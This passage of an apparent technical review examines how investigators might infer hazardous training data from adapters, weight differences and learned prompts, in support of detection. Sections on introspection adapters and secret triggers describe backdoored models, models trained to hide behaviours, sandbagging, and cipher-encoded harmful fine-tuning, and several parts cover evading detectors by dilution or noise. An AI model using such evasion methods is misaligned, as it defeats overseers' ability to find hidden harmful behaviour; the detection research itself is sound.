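(The figure for u₁ differs slightly from 0.976 because it comes from a separate run.)

The input direction did worst, as expected from the algebra. The singular values contain no directions, yet they came within 0.02 of u₁, so the categories must also have differed in how far and how evenly they moved the weights. Each category came from its own image collection, so some of the signal could again be dataset identity.

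Africa and colleagues checked this with birds from two sources, a standard collection of bird photographs and a genus of woodpeckers in a nature database. A classifier trained on birds from both sources separated them from everything else with an AUROC of 0.957. When it was trained on one source and tested on the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which source it was trained on. Both scores are well above 0.5, so u₁ does encode the subject, as the researchers argue, but the drop is large. Part of the drop may be because woodpeckers are an unrepresentative sample of birds, and part is probably because u₁ also encodes which dataset the images came from.

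### Age as a stand-in

Africa and colleagues used proxy supervision, which means training a detector on a harmless property related to the one they care about, and never tested a CSAM adapter. Their proxy was the apparent age of the people in the training images. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and a classifier using u₁ separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between image collections can't explain the result.

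The team then tested this age detector on 627 adapters for genera, birds, scenes and other subjects unrelated to age. The detector is a three-way classifier with no "none of these" option, so its best possible output is a probability close to a third for each age group. Its highest probability for each adapter averaged 0.367 and never exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for a confident error. The result was the same for 100 adapters trained on faces without age labels. Two detectors that looked for unusual adapters, without learning from labelled ages, would not have helped here, because their scores for the age adapters were at chance (0.49).

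These results show that an investigator can learn to detect a safety-relevant property using adapters that are legal to make, but not that the detector would recognise CSAM. An age detector should flag an adapter for children's portraits or school photographs just as readily as an abusive one, and the 627 unrelated adapters don't test for that kind of false alarm. A working screen would also need a detector for sexual content, and even then an adapter could trigger both because its maker trained it on separate pictures of clothed children and naked adults. Gaussian probing separated CSAM from adult pornography, but it was trained on real CSAM adapters, which most investigators can't obtain. Running the age detector on those 126 adapters would test how far the legal proxy can replace them.

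Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on their own harmless adapters. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on age, compared with 0.993 for u₁, and 0.860 on genus, compared with 0.987. On the seven categories it scored slightly higher than u₁, 0.986 compared with 0.976, and combining the two methods gave 0.993 to 0.995. These results may slightly understate how well Gaussian probing can perform, because the team recorded activity in only one part of the network, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining several layers worked better.

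Another test used adapters that produced people of a given age only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The AUROC for age was 0.83, down from 1.00 on matching adapters without a trigger. It was highest for children, at 0.96, and lowest for youths, at 0.68. The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 0.33, which is the accuracy of random guessing among three equally common classes. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the number of classes, so the result for youths is much weaker than the paper's comparison suggests.

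Both teams also tried simple alterations to the adapter files, and both detectors mostly still worked. Africa and colleagues found two other moderately effective ways to evade detection and withheld the details.

### From one subject to a proportion

The UK study also tested whether a detector's score follows the share of a given kind of record in the fine-tuning set, which the work on language-model weights does not do. The team trained 270 adapters on mixtures of child and adult faces, with 30 at each level from 10% to 90% children, and scored them with the age detector, which had not been trained on any mixtures. The probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the true share, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

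The score rises with the proportion of training images that show children, but it doesn't directly give that proportion. The child probability passed one half only when about 55% of the images showed children, so an investigator who used one half as the cut-off would usually miss an adapter trained on 40%. The investigator could correct for this by training adapters at known proportions, plotting their scores, and using the curve to convert the target's score into a proportion. If that curve were roughly a straight line, a correlation of 0.94 would mean a typical error of about nine percentage points. By Suri and Evans's formula for direct estimates, that is as accurate as looking at about 30 random images from an evenly mixed set. It would be enough to distinguish 25% from 75%, but not 1% from none.

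Small shares of the training data matter most for illegal images, and the team tested these separately. They mixed pictures of faces into the training sets of adapters for an unrelated harmless subject, then tried to tell the mixed adapters from the pure ones. With 5–10% faces, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88, and by 50% it was 1.00. A score of 0.80 could help a hosting site decide which uploads to review first, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

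The real task would also be harder, because abuse images in a collection of adult pornography would share most of their content with the other pictures, whereas faces in a set of landscapes, for example, are a new kind of subject. The experiment most relevant to a child-protection body would mix a small share of child faces into a set of adult faces and vary that share. The lowest share in the graded mixtures was 10%.

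Africa and colleagues also note that each of their main adapters had learned one concept, while adapters in circulation may cover several or result from repeated rounds of fine-tuning. If an adapter covers several subjects, the strongest direction may belong to any of them.

### Why images may be easier than text

Han and colleagues also found that faces were much easier to recognise from image adapters than emotions were from text adapters. The model of a cue and an added direction may explain why. When someone trains an adapter on pictures of one subject, nearly every training step pushes the weights in the same direction. A fine-tuning set for a chatbot usually covers many subjects, and the few details that make a protocol hazardous supply only a small part of the training signal.

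The labels also differ in how much judgement they require. A child's face is visible in the image, so two people will mostly agree on whether one is there, and a model has to represent the face to draw it. Whether a virology method would materially help someone cause serious harm depends on what that person already knows and what else they can find. A language model can learn to reproduce the method without representing whether it would help.

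Training on some hazardous text may have effects more like those of training on images. A set containing only working exploits has a consistent format and purpose, so training on it might produce one dominant direction, much as a backdoor does. The investigator would again need comparison adapters trained on harmless code, to avoid building a detector for code in general. Neither team tried its method on a language model.

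## Estimating the data mixture without a collection of labelled models

Most of the methods so far need a collection of models with known training data, and for hazardous data that means making or obtaining dangerous models. Several recent methods for language models avoid this by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model on some sample text. Depending on the method, the investigator gets a set of proportions, a collection of texts or the name of a topic. Only the first gives an estimate of how much hazardous data the fine-tuning set contained, but the investigator can read and label the texts, or use the topic to decide where to look.

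### WARP: from weights to proportions

For any text, one can calculate how the base model's weights would change if a developer trained on it. If that change points in roughly the same direction as the actual weight difference, the fine-tuning set may have contained similar text. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, use this idea to estimate what share of a fine-tuning set came from each of several domains. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who developed PropInfer.) The investigator needs a list of the domains, such as news, recipes and chemistry, and labelled sample texts from each. The algorithm then has five steps:

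1. Blend the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different ratios, θₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ_base + αₜθ_fine-tuned, with αₜ between 0 and 1. The blends stand in for the checkpoints that the developer passed through in training and didn't release.
2. At each blend, calculate the change in weights that would most quickly improve the model's predictions on each sample text. This is the negative gradient, −g.
3. Project that change onto the direction v that leads from the blend to the fine-tuned model. The text's score is (−g · v)/‖v‖.
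4. Rescale the scores at each blend to run from 0 to 1, and average them within each domain.
5. Convert the averages into proportions.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning moved them from (0, 0) to (3, 4), a distance of 5. A chemistry text that would push the weights by (1, 2) scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2.2. A recipe that would push them by (2, −1) scores (2 × 3 − 1 × 4)/5 = 0.4. The chemistry text fits the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights much better. If the blends lie on a straight line between the two models, v points the same way at all of them, so only the gradients differ between blends.

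The simplest version of the last step is a formula called softmax:

πₖ = exp(mₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ)

Here mₖ is the average score of domain k, πₖ is its estimated share, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the formula favours the highest scores. This example uses invented scores for three domains:

| Domain | Average score | Score ÷ 0.2 | Exponential | Share if τ = 0.2 | Share if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
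| News | 0.6 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 55% | 38% |
| Recipes | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 33% | 34% |
| Chemistry | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12% | 28% |

The same scores give an estimate of 12% or 28% chemistry data, depending on τ, and an investigator would need models with known mixtures to find out which τ is right. Softmax is also badly suited to small proportions. It can never return zero, and with τ = 0.2 and only two domains, it returns 1% for one of them only if their average scores differ by 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

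The alternative is to replace softmax with a small neural network that learns the conversion from models with known mixtures. Huang, Goyal and colleagues tested both versions on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using four standard text datasets and treating each class in a dataset as a domain. For each dataset they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 records. The neural network learned from 32 of the resulting models at a time and made estimates for the other eight. These are the average errors (MAE), where 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points per domain:

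| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on the sample texts | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a network trained on 32 labelled models | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The best results therefore require labelled models. Without them, the error nearly doubles on BERT and rises by about a fifth on GPT-2. The paper says the softmax version beat every baseline, but its results show that membership inference did better on BERT. The comparison favours membership inference, because the researchers set its threshold to maximise its accuracy, which an investigator without the training data could not do. In a separate test on GPT-2 models trained on news articles, the softmax version's error was between 0.175 and 0.193, depending on the length of training, compared with 0.179 for guessing equal shares.

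Even with the neural network, the results on GPT-2 were weak. By Suri and Evans's formula for direct estimates, the network's estimates for the four news topics were as accurate as those from reading about 90 random records for BERT, but only about 8 for GPT-2. On a dataset with ten topics, the GPT-2 error was 0.063, compared with 0.069 for guessing that every topic had an equal share. Real fine-tuning sets can easily cover more than ten topics.

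The network's error on BERT rose from 0.046 to 0.074 when Huang, Goyal and colleagues replaced the blends with real checkpoints saved during training. They suggest that real training follows a noisier path than the smooth one the blends give. If so, a regulator who made a developer hand over its checkpoints wouldn't get a better estimate from this kind of method.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to hazardous data. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The domains were also unusual, such as the star ratings in a set of Yelp reviews. Researchers normally use these datasets to train classifiers. If the models here were learning to predict the class, the mixture of domains was also the mixture of correct answers. That would leave an especially clear trace, because a classifier learns how common each answer is. A chatbot's training data has no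 equivalent of these class labels.

The investigator also needs samples of the hazardous domain. The experiments used 2,500 sample texts, so a test with five domains, one of them hazardous, would need 500 hazardous texts. The softmax version calculates gradients for these texts without training on them, so it doesn't produce a dangerous model, but someone still has to obtain and store the texts. The samples should also resemble the developer's own data, and in the experiments both came from the same source. If the developer used a domain the investigator left out, the method will divide its share among the others, because the estimates always add up to 100%. A hazardous virology protocol also probably pushes the weights in much the same direction as a harmless one.

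### Finding text that rebuilds the model

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already used the same geometry for a different purpose. They searched a large pool of public text for a small set that, used as training data, would bring the base model close to the fine-tuned one. Their method, SELECT, also compares each text's gradient with the weight difference and blends the two models to imitate missing checkpoints.

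SELECT adds one text at a time, choosing whichever best keeps the sum of the gradients pointing along the weight difference. Taking all the texts with the best scores fails because they tend to be near-copies of one another. To search a large pool with less compute, SELECT uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, compressed to 4,096 numbers. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, it also supplies a label for every text in the pool.

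The researchers fine-tuned a mid-sized GPT-2 on 10,000 records and then used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy on the original task:

| Original task | Random passages | Highest scores | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 66% | 48% | 80% | 88% |
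| Factual articles, 14 categories | 40% | 20% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 53% | 64% | 81% |

They also tried SELECT on Llama models fine-tuned to continue ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. For the three-billion-parameter model, random text gave a perplexity of 3.3, SELECT gave 2.3 and the real training data gave 2.0. But for the one-billion-parameter model, choosing the text with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61) without using the weight difference.

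The text SELECT chooses is usable for training a model, but it is a poor guide to what the developer used. On the news task, the distance in meaning between the chosen passages and the real training records was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. Replacing every passage with a real training record brought the distance down to 0.685. By this measure, SELECT got only about a tenth of the way from random text to the real data, even though it recovered most of the accuracy.

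SELECT's results also depend on the pool. For the news task, a pool of Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy and a pool of short film reviews gave 36%. An investigator who searched a pool with no hazardous text would get back the closest harmless text, perhaps a thousand virology abstracts, whether or not the fine-tuning set was hazardous. If the pool contained hazardous text, the search could produce a small dataset for rebuilding a dangerous model.

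The method doesn't estimate a proportion either. The investigator decides how many texts to select, and Morris and colleagues didn't test whether the selected texts have the same mix of subjects as the training data. SELECT is more promising when the pool contains the real training data. Its results improved steadily as the researchers raised the share of real training records in the pool from 10% to about 90%, which suggests that it can identify some of them. That could help an investigator who suspects that a developer used a hazardous dataset already in circulation, although dataset inference addresses that question more directly.

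### Reading the topic from unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject slightly changes its activations, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses these changes to identify the subject. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models but no text about the suspected subject.

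They run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activity in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then subtract the base model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. Because the texts are unrelated, their individual effects largely cancel out, and the average shows the shift that fine-tuning produced across all of them.

The researchers interpret this shift in two ways. First, they insert it into a prompt designed to make the model name what the inserted activity represents, and list the 20 most likely tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they add an enlarged version of the shift to the model's activity while it answers unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model responded with a pitch for high-growth shares.

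They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models built from seven base models with one to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts about subjects such as baking from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six on a game about hiding a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the readings, asked the models up to five questions, and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. For comparison, another agent had no readings but could ask 50 questions.

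| Agent | Broad objective correct | Most details correct |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The lens detects what a model learned, which can differ from what its training records contained, so a correct reading can still be misleading about the data. The cat model's training set contained only numbers, and a rule for labelling records about cats would have marked none of them, yet the most prominent words in the readings included "cat" and "kitty".

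The method also works when the investigator has the wrong starting model, for example if they had only the original LLaMA to compare with ChatDoctor. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing some of their models with the base model that had not yet had chat training. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that the last, narrow stage of training leaves the strongest trace.

### How quickly the topic disappears in a mixture

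All of these models had trained almost entirely on one subject, which Minder and colleagues suspected was why the traces were so clear. If every training record is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. To check, they removed the shift from the models' activity. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

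The researchers then kept the same 40,000 training documents and mixed in increasing amounts of unrelated web text:

| Web documents added | Share of the set on the original subject | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Clear |
| 4,000 | 91% | Much weaker, and gone in one of three models |
| 40,000 | 50% | No agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic |
| 80,000 | 33% | Text produced with the enlarged shift was close to normal for all three models |

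In the model whose trace vanished at 91%, the added text also weakened the false beliefs the model was supposed to learn. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned as their traces faded.

This is a serious limitation for detecting hazardous data. The amount of text on the original subject never changed, so the trace depends on how uniform the fine-tuning set is, and a developer could hide it by adding harmless documents. Most developers wouldn't need to, because ordinary fine-tuning sets are already mixed, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after general chat training. If a set with half its text on one subject leaves a trace this faint, a varied set with 5% hazardous text would probably leave none that the lens could detect.

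Comparing the models' predictions may work better than comparing their internal activity. *Diff Mining* (2026) identifies tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability than the base model does. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens in every mixture tested, from pure fine-tuning data to one third fine-tuning data and two thirds web text, and its agents also did better. The paper did not test more diluted mixtures. Similarly, the supervised classifiers in Rane's *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identified which of five domains an adapter came from 64% of the time using its outputs, 61% using its internal activity and 42% using simple statistics of its weights.

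False alarms are another problem, because an investigator who searches many layers and directions will find almost any word somewhere. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) translated into words the strongest directions of three adapters that had learned to play a text game about household tasks. For each adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in some layer and direction, so a word's best rank couldn't distinguish one adapter from another.

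Some words also appear regardless of the training data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses sentences to describe activity differences in test models that each had a target word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different target word. An investigator who finds "virus" or "toxin" should run the same procedure on several harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base model and ignore any word that also appears for those.

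### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model usually fails to name its training topic when asked directly, but Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that an added adapter can make it do so. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model on known topics, then trained a single extra adapter to make any of those copies name its own topic. Someone can then attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it, "What topic were you trained on?"

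This approach does use a large collection of labelled models. The first experiment trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100. Each model was meant to mention a particular topic only after receiving a secret code. For one base model, Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. None of the test topics appeared in the adapter's training, so an investigator might be able to train it on harmless topics and then use it to find hazardous ones.

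This approach would probably work only for models made in the same way as those in the training collection. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the news stories a model had learned from, and it scored 4.22. When they swapped the two adapters, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about the same as asking without an adapter. The method also recovered none of the 100 secret codes, so it could reveal a hidden topic but not the code that triggers it.

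*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the approach more general by using a bigger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and about 600 training models with many kinds of learned behaviour. The researchers tested the resulting adapter on 56 models that others had given a hidden behaviour and trained not to admit it. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

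Of all this work, another of their tests comes closest to using hazardous training data. They taught nine models to read and write in various ciphers, using 20,000 harmless exchanges, and then trained them on 317 harmful exchanges entirely in cipher. Someone inspecting the fine-tuning set would see only harmless or scrambled text. With the adapter attached, five guesses drawn from the models' answers included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. In their answers, the models revealed that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher.

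The harmful exchanges made up only about 1.6% of the records, but they came last, in a stage of their own. They might have been much harder to detect if the researchers had mixed them in with the harmless ones. It is therefore misleading to compare this figure with the much larger share that the Activation Difference Lens needed.

These adapters also produce many false positives. Shenoy and colleagues report that when a model has none of the behaviours in the training collection, its answers still tend to describe it as having one. In their test for deliberate underperformance, 33.0% of the answers from two models that underperform on purpose described such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. They had no harmless models of the same size as controls, so the adapter's false positive rate on such models is unknown.

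None of the adapters estimates a proportion. In about 100 of the training models used by Shenoy and colleagues, only 6% to 15% of the records showed the behaviour, but the adapter learned to describe the behaviour, not how common it was. Teaching an adapter to report the hazardous share of a fine-tuning set would probably require a collection of models trained on data with known hazardous shares, which an investigator would be trying to do without.

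Specific facts seem to be harder to recover than behaviours. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a reader model to describe about 17,000 small weight changes, each of which had taught the original model one fact or behaviour. They also included blank and random changes to train the reader to output that it had found nothing. On new weight changes, at least one of 100 attempted descriptions was correct for 16% of the behaviours, but for only 2% of the facts. A hazardous protocol consists largely of facts, so a reader like this would be more likely to detect that a model had become willing to help with dangerous requests than to recover the protocol it had learned. Chen and colleagues point out that their results don't show that the reader can extract training data.

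A general-purpose AI model might eventually be able to read weights without special training, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small language models and asked what language each had learned from. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra had answered the same kind of question correctly six times out of six. Claude did correctly describe some of the networks' computations, so its difficulty was specifically with identifying the training data. It seems to have given the most likely guess instead.

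## Inferring properties from a learned prompt alone

When a developer releases only a learned prompt, the base model's weights are unchanged, so there is no weight difference to study and everything that training added is in the prompt. Wu and colleagues showed at the USENIX Security conference in 2024 that a prompt can be enough to infer facts about the images it was trained on. Their experiments remain the main evidence. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated them on other visual prompts or tried property inference on the prompts used with language models.

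### How developers train a prompt

The visual prompts in that study adapt an image classifier to a new task. The developer resizes every training image to 224 × 224 pixels and adds the same 30-pixel border to each. The border covers 224² − 164² = 23,280 pixels, and with three colour values per pixel it has 69,840 adjustable numbers. The developer also reassigns the model's existing outputs, so that its first category now stands for the first label of the new task, and so on. Training then adjusts the border δ to maximise

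Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its correct label.

Training a learned prompt (often called a soft prompt) for a language model works in much the same way. The developer adjusts the prompt's vectors P to raise p(y | P, X), the probability of the right output y for the input X. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 vectors, or 409,600 numbers for Llama-2-7B. A variant called prefix tuning adds trained vectors inside every attention layer.

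Both kinds of training reward only the correct label or answer. Huang and colleagues found that training a chatbot only on its answers hid much of the content of the patients' messages, so a learned prompt might also reveal little about its training inputs.

### Why a small file can still reveal a proportion

A prompt's small size also seems to be a reason to expect it to reveal little. The border has 0.08% as many parameters as the largest model Wu and colleagues used, and they thought it natural to assume that so few parameters would heavily compress any information about the training data.

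A proportion takes very little space to store. Seven bits can specify any whole-number percentage, and the border could hold that many even if each of its 69,840 numbers stored only one bit. A small file limits how many separate records a prompt can store, which matters for data extraction, but the prompt can still reflect an average over the whole training set. Training tends to produce averages because every image affects the same border.

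*LoRA-Leak* (2025) gives a similar warning about adapters. Membership inference against LoRA fine-tuned models reached an AUROC of 0.775 when the attacker used the base model for comparison, so the small share of parameters that LoRA trains can give a misleading impression of safety.

### What the pixel borders revealed

Wu and colleagues assumed an investigator who has the prompt, knows the base model and has similar images. They used three collections of faces (CelebA, UTKFace and AFAD) and one of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10). For each, they trained 2,000 shadow prompts and 400 target prompts on separate images. The training sets had 500 or 2,000 images, and the face sets were 30% or 70% male. For CelebA and UTKFace, they also varied the share of young people between 30% and 70%.

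The meta-classifier was an ordinary image classifier. The researchers filled the middle of each border with zeros, treated the result as a picture, and trained the classifier to recognise which kind of training set it came from. These are its accuracies on the target prompts for three base models, where guessing would give 50%:

| Images and task | Property | ResNet-18 | BiT-M | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
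| CelebA, facial attributes | Share male | 99.75% | 99.25% | 93.00% |
| CelebA, facial attributes | Share young | 93.00% | 90.75% | 81.00% |
| UTKFace, race | Share male | 80.50% | 80.50% | 82.00% |
| UTKFace, race | Share young | 81.75% | 87.50% | 84.00% |
| AFAD, age group | Share male | 80.75% | 78.00% | 72.25% |
| All four collections | Number of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, someone who looked at a few random training images and went with the majority would correctly distinguish a 30% proportion from a 70% one 78% of the time with three images and 87% of the time with seven. The results for UTKFace and AFAD are about as informative as looking at between one and seven photographs. The best CelebA result, 399 prompts out of 400, is as informative as looking at about 45.

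CelebA may have been easier because of its task. The prompts sorted faces by whether the person was attractive, had their mouth slightly open, or was wearing lipstick. Far more women than men wear lipstick, so changing the share of men also changes the mix of correct labels. The meta-classifier may have detected that mix instead of anything about the faces themselves. Suri and Evans had kept the label balance equal in their census experiments to remove this kind of clue, but Wu and colleagues did not.

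The meta-classifier may have achieved its perfect scores on dataset size by detecting how long each prompt was trained. All the target prompts trained for 50 passes through their data, so those with 2,000 images received four times as many updates as those with 500. Varying the shadow prompts' training from 30 to 70 passes made little difference to the attack, but that range is too narrow to cancel out a fourfold difference in updates. A better test would equalize the updates by comparing 500 images used for 200 passes with 2,000 images used for 50.

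The attack could also make finer distinctions. With ResNet-18 on CelebA, it correctly identified whether the training data was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% male for 90.25% of the prompts. If its errors followed a bell curve, that accuracy would imply a typical error of six or seven percentage points. The attack also identified the dataset size from six options, including 1,750 and 1,800, with 95.40% accuracy.

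The method was fairly cheap. On CelebA, 400 shadow prompts worked about as well as 2,000.

### Similar images, the same model and added noise

The attack's accuracy at inferring the shares of men and young people fell close to chance when the shadow prompts were trained on a different image collection. Accuracy also fell sharply when the shadow prompts were for a different base model. Different classifiers are steered by different border patterns, so what the meta-classifier learns from one model's prompts doesn't transfer well to another's.

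Membership inference on visual prompts was less demanding. For a prompt trained on CIFAR10's images of objects and animals, the best attack identified training images with about 86% accuracy, even when the shadow data contained only faces. Accuracy reached 93% on AFAD when the shadow data also came from AFAD. But the prompts in these tests were trained for 1,000 passes instead of 50, and membership inference worked better the more a prompt had overfitted its training images.

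Wu and colleagues also tried to hide the properties by adding random noise to the finished prompts. When the investigator didn't expect the noise, a standard deviation of 2 reduced the attack's accuracy on CelebA and UTKFace almost to that of guessing. But noise this strong badly damaged the prompts. In one example, accuracy on an eight-way task fell from 33.95% to 10.55%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

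An investigator who expected the noise could add the same amount to the shadow prompts. The attack then worked almost as well at a standard deviation of 1, and it could still infer dataset size at 5. One likely reason is that the property affects the whole border, so the meta-classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of noisy pixels, while the base model receives a distorted picture. Membership was much easier to hide. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 brought membership inference attacks close to guessing and left the CIFAR10 prompt usable.

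These prompts were not very good. An accuracy of 33.95% on an eight-way task is far too low for a useful product, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that visual prompts can't yet rival fine-tuned models. Better prompts might reveal more or less about their training data.

### Membership leakage from text prompts

Wu and colleagues named text prompts as a subject for future work. The research since then has mostly tested membership inference, with conflicting results.

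Early results suggested that soft prompts leak very little. *Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack set to wrongly flag 1% of records that had not been used. The attack caught 1.1% of the records used to train a soft prompt, which is no better than chance. When the developer instead pasted a few example records directly into the model's input, the attack caught 52%.

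In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several fine-tuning methods on Llama-2-7B. Across three datasets and four attacks, the highest AUROC was 0.58 for soft prompts, 0.62 for prefix tuning and 0.85 for LoRA. Longer training made the LoRA adapters leak more but had little effect on the prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues used a stronger attack, with eight shadow models, on soft prompts for RoBERTa, an older language model. The attack scored 0.561 on a set of film reviews, and 0.526 when they trained the prompt with differential privacy.

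Hou and colleagues offer an explanation based on how attention works. With a prefix of one vector, the output of a single attention layer becomes

a·s + (1 − a)·t

where t is the output without the prefix, s is a fixed vector that the prefix supplies, and a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The prefix can add s and turn down everything else, but within that layer it can't change how the model weighs the user's words against one another. That leaves little room to memorise a particular record. It may leave plenty for a fact about the whole training set, because s is the same for every input.

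A stronger attack worked much better against prefix tuning than earlier ones. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, trained a comparison model in the same way as the target, on a different part of the same dataset. When the target was trained without differential privacy, their attack had an AUROC of 1.00 against prefix tuning on all six datasets. The low scores in earlier work may therefore partly reflect weak attacks.

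However, these prefixes were large, with 130 million trainable parameters compared with one million for the LoRA adapters in the same study. The adapters also scored 1.00 on five of the six datasets, so their smaller size gave them little protection. The evidence on data extraction is less clear, because Marek and colleagues describe prefix tuning as the most vulnerable method in their results and the least vulnerable in their discussion.

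We can't predict from any of these scores how well property inference would work on a text prompt. With the pixel borders, a little noise hid which images were in the training set but not what proportion of them showed men. A soft prompt could also reveal nothing about any one record and still reflect the mix of data it was trained on.

### What a text prompt reveals about its task

A soft prompt carries some information about its training set as a whole. In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) trained prompts for 26 language tasks and found that prompts for similar tasks tended to be close together. They used this closeness to choose a good starting prompt for a new task, which let them skip 69% of the candidates and keep 90% of the best possible improvement.

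An investigator might use the same comparison to guess whether an unlabelled prompt was for answering questions or judging sentiment. The type of task is a much coarser property than the share of records on one subject. The method also used prompts saved early in training, but an outsider would normally have only the final prompt.

A learned prompt also depends on its random starting point. *Task Prompt Vectors* (2024) found that prompts trained for the same task from different starting points can end up far apart. Subtracting the starting prompt from the finished one gave a better measure of how similar two tasks were. But an outsider would need the starting prompts, which the developer may not have saved.

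One way around this is to compare what the prompts do to the model. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) measures how many of the same neurons two prompts activate. Two files with very different numbers could look alike under this measure if they had similar effects, as with Gaussian probing of image adapters.

The closest work to a test for hazardous data concerns a learned prompt for image generators. In a technique called Textual Inversion, the user trains one or more vectors on several pictures of a subject. The vectors act as a new word, and anyone who adds the file to their own copy of the model can use that word to generate the subject. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*, built a detector that examines only this file. One of their measures compares its vectors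 with reference vectors for harmful categories, such as sexual content and graphic violence, and takes the closest match:

score = max over p of cos(e, p)

Here e is the uploaded vector, p is a reference vector, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The detector can also check whether the file matches its public description, which would help against uploaders who disguise a harmful file with innocent example pictures.

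Xu and colleagues report that they can detect malicious files without generating any images. But a Textual Inversion file normally represents one subject, so nearly all of its training pictures show that subject and there is no mixture to estimate.

### From faces to a hazardous proportion

The pixel-border results show that a small trained object can reflect the make-up of its training set, but the shares in those experiments were never below 10%. In a set of 2,000 images, going from 30% to 70% male changes 800 images, while going from no hazardous images to 1% changes only 20. An attack with a typical error of six or seven percentage points would not detect a one-point change.

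Sex and apparent age are also visible in every face, so every image in the set shifted the border in one direction or the other. A rare hazardous record, by contrast, has to be detected among a large majority of records that vary in many other ways.

The test sets also had equal numbers of prompts from each class. If one prompt in 100 on a hosting site came from mostly hazardous data, a test that was right 80% of the time for both kinds of prompt would raise about 25 false alarms for every hazardous prompt it caught.

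The investigator would need hazardous records to train shadow prompts, just as for shadow models, but the prompts might be safer to make than the models. If a soft prompt mainly steers abilities the base model already has, training one on dangerous protocols would probably add less new chemistry knowledge to the model than full fine-tuning. The prompt could still make the model more likely to reveal information it already contains, so the investigator would need to keep the shadow prompts secure.

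As with circuit breaking, even a prompt correctly found to have been trained on hazardous data could be part of a safety tool. Wu and colleagues studied visual prompts that adapt classifiers, which can't generate images, so a prompt whose training data included a large share of violent or abusive images could well belong to a content-moderation system.

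## Designing a test for hazardous text

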